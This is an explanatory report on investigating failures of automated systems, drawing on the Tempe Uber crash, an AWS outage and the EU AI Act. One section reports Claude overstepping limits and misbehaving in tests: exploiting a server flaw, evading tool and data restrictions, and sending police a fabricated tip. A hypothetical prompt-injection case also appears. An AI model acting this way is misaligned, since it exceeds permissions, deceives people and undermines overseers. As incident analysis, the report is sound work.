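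Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 19 obstacles produce more than 500,000. Yaacov and colleagues therefore estimate each element's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. In the depot, vehicle 4's crossing scores 1, while the wet floor and the heavy load score ½ each. The score measures how few changes would prevent the failure, not blame.

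Their program first simulates 50 random removals to estimate these scores. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that made no difference. They tested it on two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more challenging MetaDrive, with 100 crashes on each of 15 track layouts. Neural networks controlled the cars. The program was not allowed to remove the obstacle that the car hit, so it could not return the trivial answer.

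In every setting, it needed fewer simulation runs than a systematic search, though the size of the reduction varied. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it took an average of 60 runs instead of 264. On a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340.

Yaacov and colleagues also used the explanations to look for the smallest change to a scene that would let the car pass safely. They compared their method with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behaviour from past runs. Each method had 400 runs. On LiteRacer, their method and random search always found a safe version, while DeCaF sometimes failed. On MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs did best. Its changes were also smaller than the others' in almost every setting. The searches typically took between seven minutes and half an hour, which is fast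 enough for an investigator but too slow for a reviewer.

A necessary explanation only has to stop the car from failing in the same way. The car might miss obstacle 6 and hit obstacle 7, so investigators have to check what happens instead. The method also tests only what the simulator contains. If the depot's simulator has no wet floors, the method will never identify the puddle. Even a perfect simulator would not reveal why a reviewer approved the route in nine seconds.

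### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose history kept disappearing

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which took 20 months, investigators used recorded data to reconstruct what the driving software had computed:

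| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
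| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no history showing that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

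By the time the software predicted a collision, preventing it would have required harder braking than the designers allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The design relied on the operator to handle the emergency, but the software gave no alert during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

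Within the braking limits in the NTSB's report, a car at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any time in the next three and a half seconds would have let the car stop in time. By the time the one-second delay began, the car could no longer stop in time. The delay probably made the crash worse, but the lost history did more to cause it.

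The investigators needed the whole sequence of classifications and the rule that discarded the history each time the classification changed. An explanation written for a reviewer would not have revealed either. It might have said "Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane", which would have been a faithful account of the prediction 2.5 seconds before impact.

The investigators also examined the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars might have interfered with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real results might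 be worse. Still, the simulation gave investigators evidence about a specific remedy. Uber later made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

### Amazon, 2025: an old plan over a new one

Automation can fail even when no planner makes a bad decision. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted online services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

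A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. On 19 October the following happened:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, started applying it, and ran into unusually long delays.
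2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a faster copy applied one of them.
3. The slow copy reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The fast copy ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one the slow copy had just applied.
5. DynamoDB's main address now led nowhere, and the system was left in a state in which no copy could apply another plan.

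Checking for a newer plan and deleting old ones are both sensible, but the order and timing of the steps caused the failure. Engineers could understand it only by putting the actions of several programs on one timeline. An explanation of why the Planner chose particular machines would have been useless, since AWS reports no fault in the plans themselves.

The engineers located the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began. The disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on them, short-term records of control that it must keep renewing. It then tried to renew so many at once that they expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually slowed incoming work and restarted machines. An investigator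 who explained only the missing addresses would have accounted for how the outage began, but not for most of its length.

AWS does not explain what delayed the slow copy, though a reliable check at the moment of overwriting would have made the delay harmless. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also planned new tests of how the server management system recovers. This is a company's account of its own failure, and outsiders don't have the records to look for causes it may have missed.

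### Anthropic, 2026: a false tip to the police

With an AI agent, investigators also have to ask why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers separate incidents in which the company's AI model, Claude, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the incidents had little effect on the outside world.

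In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the incident when Anthropic told them in October, almost three months later.

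A reviewer who saw the false homicide tip before Claude submitted it would hardly have needed an explanation, because the tip was plainly invented. The investigators had to find out why the test allowed Claude to send it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

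In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the loose instructions were a contextual factor. They explain how Claude could submit a form, but not why it made up a sighting near a murder scene. That fabrication was a cognitive error, and its origin in training remains unclear. Anthropic classes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. The term usefully connects separate cases but doesn't explain what causes them. It also seems a poor fit for the false tip, since no instruction prevented Claude from submitting a form.

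The remedies address several factors. Anthropic is changing its training, and it has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A Korean forum's summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits would probably have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company does not want to depend on good instructions alone.

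### Hindsight and the search for one culprit

Investigators know how the incident turned out, which the people involved did not know when they acted. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had been told the outcome judged it more likely, based on what they had read, than those who had not.

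A nine-second approval can look careless to an investigator who has seen photographs of the two wrecked vehicles, so the investigator needs to compare it with other approvals. Suppose the depot's reviewers approved 2,000 long routes that month, 1,800 of them in under ten seconds, and only this one ended in a collision. The quick approval was normal, so it can't explain by itself why this trip went wrong. The investigator could also give ten other reviewers the same notice and camera view, mixed in with ordinary cases, without telling them about the collision. If nine of them approve the route, punishing the original reviewer is unlikely to prevent the next crash.

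An investigator can easily make a similar mistake with the Tempe timeline, because it counts down to an impact that nobody in the car expected, so each new classification looks like a missed warning. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the software may well have reclassified many objects without harm. This does not excuse the design, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and engineers could have planned for that without knowing about this crash.

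With hindsight, an investigator may also be tempted to stop at the first person or part that failed. Before the October report, Anthropic had investigated four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests and was the obvious party to blame. Anthropic also found two problems that correcting the configuration would not have fixed: Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and it was willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

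Anthropic's search for further cases shows how easily an investigation can miss incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which should help if Anthropic's own staff have settled on a convenient explanation.

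The NTSB's conclusions about Tempe show how hard it is to avoid naming a main culprit. The agency does not assign blame, but it must determine a "probable cause", and it chose the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The finding about the operator rests on good evidence. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

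However, the NTSB also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, and found that Uber had done too little to guard against them. It made recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of motor vehicle administrators. If Uber had replaced only the operator, the next one would have had the same tedious job, in a car that still discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified the pedestrian.

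## What must be recorded so that a decision can be explained later?

Suppose vehicle 12 collided on a Tuesday and the investigator starts work the following Monday. Over the weekend, engineers retrained the planner, so the version that chose the longer aisle no longer runs. The depot's tracking system keeps vehicle positions for only 48 hours, so nobody can tell what traffic data the planner received. The planner also picks at random when two routes score almost the same, so even the old version with the old data might choose differently.

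The investigator could have the new planner route vehicle 12 again, using a guess at Tuesday's traffic. If it picks the short aisle, the cause could be the retraining, a wrong guess about traffic or chance. The reviewer may remember what was on the screen but never saw most of the planner's inputs. The depot therefore has to save the evidence when the planner makes each decision, before anyone knows which decisions will matter.

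### EASA's objective EXP-09

Under EASA's objective EXP-09, a company seeking approval should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. Five "anticipated means of compliance" describe how a company could meet the objective. Under EXP-09-1, recording starts automatically, before or when the system starts, and continues for as long as the system operates.

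The other four depend on what the data is for. The organisation using the system needs data to monitor whether daily operations are safe. The developer needs it to check that the system still performs as expected, for example by looking for inputs that have drifted from those it was designed for. Official investigators need it to reconstruct an accident.

| | Routine monitoring (EXP-09-2 and 09-3) | Investigation (EXP-09-4 and 09-5) |
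|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect deviations from expected behaviour and follow trends | Reconstruct what happened before one event |
| System data | Nature, time and severity of each deviation, with the inputs and outputs around it | Exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and any relevant unexpected behaviour |
| Human data | Enough to detect deviations while a person is using the system | Enough to identify when cooperation broke down, possibly including voice recordings and images of the workstation |
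| Storage | No crash protection needed | Memory that lasts for long periods without power and, on aircraft, survives a crash |
| Retrieval | Timely access, with automatic processing of long periods | Tools for finding and reading damaged memory |

The depot needs both. Monitoring might have shown that trips through the longer aisle took ten seconds more than predicted on 12 days in two months, all of them rainy. Someone could then have found the leaking roof before the collision. But those monthly figures would not show what vehicle 4 did in the last two seconds before impact.

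EASA allows one recorder to serve several purposes, and often prefers a dedicated recording system to one inside the AI system. A related objective, EXP-08, adds to the record the results of the system's own checks on its inputs, outputs and confidence. These show an investigator whether the system had detected unfamiliar conditions and whether anyone received a warning.

The five means of compliance describe what the data must make possible but let the company choose which fields to record. They don't mention software versions or random numbers. A company could therefore keep a perfect record of inputs and outputs that shows what a learned planner did but gives investigators no way to find out why.

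### A decision record for vehicle 12

The depot's decision record needs at least seven fields:

| Field | Entry for vehicle 12 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Vehicle positions, load weight and time of day, each with its time of arrival | What information did the planner have? |
| Model and configuration | Planner version 4.2; flagging limit 40% | Which planner chose the route, and under what settings? |
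| Random seed | 58213 | Did chance affect the choice? |
| Candidate actions and scores | Longer aisle −6; short aisle −7 | What did the planner reject, and by how much? |
| Constraints in force | Both aisles open; speed limit 2 metres a second | What limited the available plans? |
| Explanation shown | "Longer aisle 60 seconds, short aisle 70 on average; no floor data" | What did the reviewer have to go on? |
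| Reviewer's response | Approved nine seconds after opening the notice; camera not opened | Did anyone check, and how? |

The words "as received" matter because organisations correct their data. Suppose the stock database listed vehicle 12's load as 80 kilograms until a clerk changed it to 400 the day after the collision. If the record only linked to the database, the investigator would find 400 and might conclude that the speed-limit code had failed to account for a heavy load. If the record contained the original 80, the investigator would know that the code never received the right weight. The first conclusion would lead the depot to repair the code, while the second would lead it to fix its weighing procedure.

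A version number is useful only if someone keeps that version, so the depot needs to archive the trained model, the settings and the software that runs them. It should also keep the exact text of the explanation, because the program that writes explanations may change too, and running it again could produce a message the reviewer never saw.

The depot should time each review from when the reviewer opened the notice. If a notice waited 20 seconds in a queue and the reviewer then spent nine seconds on it, timing from when the system sent it would give a 29-second review and make the reviewer look much more careful. The depot should also keep records of decisions that no rule flagged, since any of them could lead to a collision.

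### Replay and what defeats it

With a complete record, an investigator can replay the decision by running the same version of the planner on the same inputs. If the planner produces the same scores and picks the same aisle, the investigator can change one input, such as the time of day, and see whether the choice changes. This is stronger evidence than a stored explanation because it tests the planner directly.

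Exact replay is hard. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for working out which machines in a group were responsible for an accident. The system requires fixed model weights (the numbers that a model learned in training), software that always gives the same output for the same input, and simulated surroundings with a known random seed. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates a repeatable series of random numbers. Suppose a planner made ten decisions in a row, and each time had a 70% chance of choosing the option it did. Without the seeds, a replay has about a 3% chance of repeating all ten.

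Du and Chen also run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, rounding down twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse a choice between two routes with nearly equal scores, and everything after that choice may differ.

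If the planner uses a forecast from an outside weather service, a replay a week later requires the original forecast, so the depot has to store it. If the model itself runs on another company's servers, that company may update or withdraw it. Even if the model is still available, Du and Chen can only repeat the run many times and report how closely the results match.

Other vehicles and people also react to what vehicle 12 does. The depot can play back vehicle 4's recorded movements when vehicle 12 takes its original route. If the investigator sends vehicle 12 down the short aisle instead, that recording may no longer be realistic, because vehicle 4 might have moved differently. The simulator would have to run vehicle 4's planner as well, and it still couldn't reproduce how the people walking past would have reacted.

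Du and Chen tested a simplified version of their method on 184 existing logs of failures by groups of AI agents, which couldn't be rerun. It identified the agent at fault 41% of the time, while language models that only read the logs did so 41% to 51% of the time. The full method did much better than such models in settings where it could replay events.

Without digital signatures, forged records led the system to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. With signatures, the forgeries failed verification and did not change the result. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but a faulty sensor can still send a wrong reading with a valid signature. These results come from simulations and language-model tests, and the system has not yet run on physical robots.

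### Flight recorders, car recorders and the ethical black box

The decision record ends when the planner issues a route, so each vehicle in the depot also needs a recorder to show what happened in the aisle. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Many cars have event data recorders, which typically save a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. In Tempe, data of this kind could have shown how fast Uber's car was going, but not that its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

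*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports that the NTSB has called for better event recording in automated vehicles. It also describes the "Molly problem", a hypothetical case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators would depend heavily on the car's record of what it observed and which road rules it applied.

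In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots. They called it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to deploy robots among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stores sensor readings, the movements the robot's controller requested, the movements the robot made, and a numerical code for each decision, optionally with a reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

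Each entry has two times, one from the robot's clock and one from the recorder's, because the clocks may disagree. It also has a checksum, a number calculated from the entry and used to detect accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who deliberately changed an entry could calculate a matching checksum. Du and Chen's signatures would protect against that.

The draft is too loose for the depot in two other ways. Its sensor, movement and decision fields are all optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. Its suggested default interval for recording movement and short-range sensor data is also two seconds. Vehicle 12 was moving at 2 metres a second and had four metres to stop, so the whole emergency could have happened between two entries.

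In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a black box data recorder in a staged warehouse accident. Volunteers played the workers, one wearing a powered suit that helps with lifting. In the story, he scuffles with a colleague, who falls and accuses him of using the suit to push. Later he continues lifting alone, and a box falls on his face. Two other volunteers, who had not seen these events, investigated by interviewing the participants and examining the recorder's data.

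They solved the second accident with high confidence. A manager blamed the worker's emotional state, but every reading had dropped to zero when he fell, which pointed to a loss of power. The researchers had indeed disconnected the power as part of the scenario. They could not resolve the scuffle. The recorder showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that he had not pushed, but a fault had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors. This was a single staged case, so it can't show how often recorder data resolves such disputes, but it suggests that a recorder should test itself and raise an alarm when a channel fails. It should also mark missing data differently from a reading of zero, so that a broken connection doesn't look like a power cut.

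Investigators also need a way to read the recorded data. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, note that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain crash data, and special software to interpret it. EASA asks companies to supply such tools and their documentation. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends software with a slider for moving through time, a 3D reconstruction of the robot and graphs of its internal variables.

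### When an agent makes the decision

Suppose the depot adds a language-model agent that reads suppliers' emails and books loading doors. One email contains hidden instructions to cancel a competitor's booking. The agent summarises the email in its memory, deletes the original, and cancels the booking an hour later based on the summary. A record of that decision would contain the summary and the cancellation, but not the email that caused them.

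*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats an incident with an agent as a trajectory, the sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory access that leads to the harmful result. Drawing on 23 experts, it lists what organisations should record when an attack compromises an agent. The most important item is the full context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step. The paper recommends storing this context where nobody can tamper with it, because manipulated text may disappear before anyone notices the incident.

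They also ask for every change to the agent's memory, the messages it exchanged with other agents, and the exact tools it used, with their inputs and outputs. A record of who delegated the task, and whose permissions the agent was using, helps locate the source of a breach. They distinguish the freedom designers intended an agent to have from the freedom it had at the time. The depot's agent might normally need approval to cancel a booking, but someone could have turned that requirement off during a busy week.

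If the email server's clock runs two minutes fast, the log could show the agent acting on an email before it arrived. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about such mismatches and say that a compromised agent could alter its own logs. The one-way flow in Winfield's black box would help prevent tampering, because an agent that can only add entries can't delete old ones. The list is preliminary and based on expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that it is enough to explain real incidents. It is also unclear how much activity before and after an incident organisations need to keep.

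### Storage, secrets and surveillance

Decision records take up little space. If the depot makes 10,000 decisions a day and each record takes 50 kilobytes, a year's records come to about 180 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video takes up much more space, since forty cameras at 2 megabits a second produce nearly 900 gigabytes a day. The depot could keep decision records for years and delete video after a few days unless someone reports an incident. But some incidents come to light only months later, as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police did, and by then the video would be gone.

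Trade secrets are harder, because replay requires the model and its developer may not want to hand it over. The developer could run the replay while the investigator watches, but then the investigation would depend on a company with a stake in the result. A better arrangement might be to deposit each version of the model with an independent party and put a digital fingerprint of it in every decision record, so that nobody could substitute another version unnoticed. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation logs from what it discloses in a report. They point out that an attacker might cause an incident so that the report reveals confidential information.

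Recording also affects people who had nothing to do with an incident. Omeiza and colleagues note that tracking a driverless car can reveal where its passengers go and when. In the depot, the record of vehicle 12's route also shows how quickly a named employee worked. Voice recordings and images of the workstation would reveal far more, though the depot could make them only while an exception is open.

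Reviewers have good reason to worry about how managers will use this data. If managers rewarded speed, reviewers would approve routes faster. If they punished every approval under ten seconds, reviewers might leave each notice open longer without checking it more carefully, and the recorded times would become useless to an investigator.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how safety-critical industries separate safety departments from operations and usually keep those departments' information out of line management and disciplinary procedures, so that staff feel able to speak openly. European aviation also removes identifying details from incident reports. In a depot with three reviewers, though, removing names would achieve little, because the time of a decision shows who was on shift.

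## What do laws and regulators require?

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and explaining AI decisions, but most of them apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, and they leave out many operational planners. If the depot were in the EU and vehicle 12 had crashed in December 2026, the Act would not have required anyone to log or explain the planner's decision.

The Act divides most duties between two organisations. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. In the depot, the provider is the company that built the planner and the deployer is the company that runs the building.

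### Which planners are high-risk

The AI Act's duties on logging, oversight and incident reporting cover only high-risk systems. A planner can become high-risk through a use listed in Annex III or through a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Both lists appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

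Annex III includes safety components used to run road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid-planning system could therefore be high-risk. The annex does not list warehouses, railways or air traffic control.

The European Union's digital omnibus amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger either. Software that only improves efficiency has no safety function, but it can still qualify under the second test. For example, a planner that schedules power stations as cheaply as possible could be a safety component if a bad schedule might black out a hospital. Providers and regulators will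 probably disagree about such cases. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on them, open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

Annex III also covers software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The depot's software would be high-risk if it gave the heaviest consignments to the loader with the fastest record, but probably not if it gave them to whoever was free.

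Vehicle 12 is a machine, and the omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's articles on logs and oversight do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on logs, transparency, oversight and incident reporting, but they need not include the deployer's duties or the right to an explanation. The depot's planner might fall outside even these requirements if a separate braking system were responsible for avoiding collisions, because the provider could argue that a bad route would not endanger anyone.

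Trains, drones, marine equipment and road vehicles are in the same part of Annex I. For them, the Act mainly instructs the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing rules for each sector.

### Dates after the digital omnibus

The omnibus postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

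Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit is enough to qualify, so a provider that sells a single copy of a grid planner in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption is hard to apply to learned planners. Retraining keeps the planner's code and purpose but replaces its policy, and neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it mentions retraining. A provider that retrains every weekend could argue that the design has never changed, and a regulator could reply that the policy is the most important part of the design.

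Article 73, on serious incidents, and Article 86, on explanations for affected people, are best read as formally in force in December 2026 but binding few operators, if any. The omnibus did not postpone them, so the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act, not just the postponed parts.

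These are the main binding duties in the EU, with the dates for Annex III systems:

| Who is owed something | What they are owed | Who owes it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions on the system's accuracy, risks and output (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Reviewer | Means to interpret, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Reviewer | Training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
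| Authorities | Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, with little effect yet |
| Affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, with little effect yet |
| Platform worker | An explanation of an automated decision | Platform | 2 December 2026, through national law |

### Logs, instructions and overseers

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. It does not mention the random seeds, rejected options or explanation texts that an investigator would need to replay a grid planner's decision.

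Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Under Article 18, the provider must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator who arrives eight months after an incident might therefore find documentation of what the planner was designed to optimise but no log of the decision that went wrong.

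Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. If Article 13 applied to the depot's planner, the provider would have to warn about wet floors, since spills and leaks are foreseeable. But a warning in the manual would satisfy this part of the article, even if it never appeared on the reviewer's screen. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

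The European Commission's text of *Article 14* deals with the people who oversee the system. The provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of wrong decisions that overseers must catch. A provider could include a page about automation bias in its training and claim to have made overseers aware of it, although reminders to check carefully did not improve people's use of advice in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment.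 The provider would find it harder to claim that reviewers could interpret the planner's output correctly if they had only −7 and −6.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This could be the most useful provision for an overloaded reviewer, because a company that gave one person 12 hours of exceptions in an eight-hour shift would struggle to show that it had provided enough support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the system's instructions for use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers have to tell affected workers and their representatives before they introduce a high-risk system at work.

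### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Near misses do not meet this definition, so if vehicle 12 had stopped a centimetre short of a worker, nobody would have had to report it, even if the planner had been high-risk.

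The word "irreversible" could also exclude many disruptions. The Amazon outage disrupted services for more than 14 hours, but engineers restored them. If a high-risk system caused a similar failure in a power grid, its provider could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. Any deaths or serious injuries would still require a report.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible because investigations can take far longer than this. The NTSB took 20 months to explain the Tempe crash.

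A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would stop the provider of a high-risk planner from changing it to test a theory without telling them first. But it might not stop routine retraining like the weekend run that replaced the depot's planner, because that was not part of an investigation.

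The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns. The definition of a reportable incident serves that aim poorly because it leaves out near misses, which usually outnumber accidents and often have the same causes. The Commission's consultation notice for the draft, *AI Act* (2025), is dated 26 September 2025, nearly eight weeks after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

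### Explanations for people affected by a decision

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, not to those who supervise the system. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on output from an Annex III system, the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

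Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure from its right to an explanation. If a grid operator cut off a district on the advice of a high-risk planner, the households could not use Article 86 to find out why. Most operational planners are outside this right, either because of that exclusion or because Annex III does not list them. Reviewers and investigators still receive the same information, because it comes through Articles 12 to 14, 26 and 73.

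The loader who keeps getting the heaviest consignments has a better case if the software allocates them according to personal performance, but would still have to show that the allocation had a significant effect. A back injury from months of heavy lifting would be much stronger evidence than one afternoon of hard work.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore takes precedence. Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR give people the right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes from their personal data without human involvement. Article 86 could matter more when a manager makes the final decision based on the software's advice.

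The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further for people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It entitles these workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports and that significantly affects them, including decisions about access to jobs and pay. The platform must provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. If it suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review and should receive a reply within two weeks.

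Platforms must also disclose the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each. This disclosure resembles a feature importance chart. Like the factory operators, a courier could learn that location counted most but not what would have won the job. The right to discuss the reasons with a person may help more. These rules protect the depot's employees only if they get their work through such a platform.

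### Aviation's rules are still proposals

In aviation, the AI Act's binding instruction is mainly for the Commission. Under Article 108, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law from 27 July 2026.

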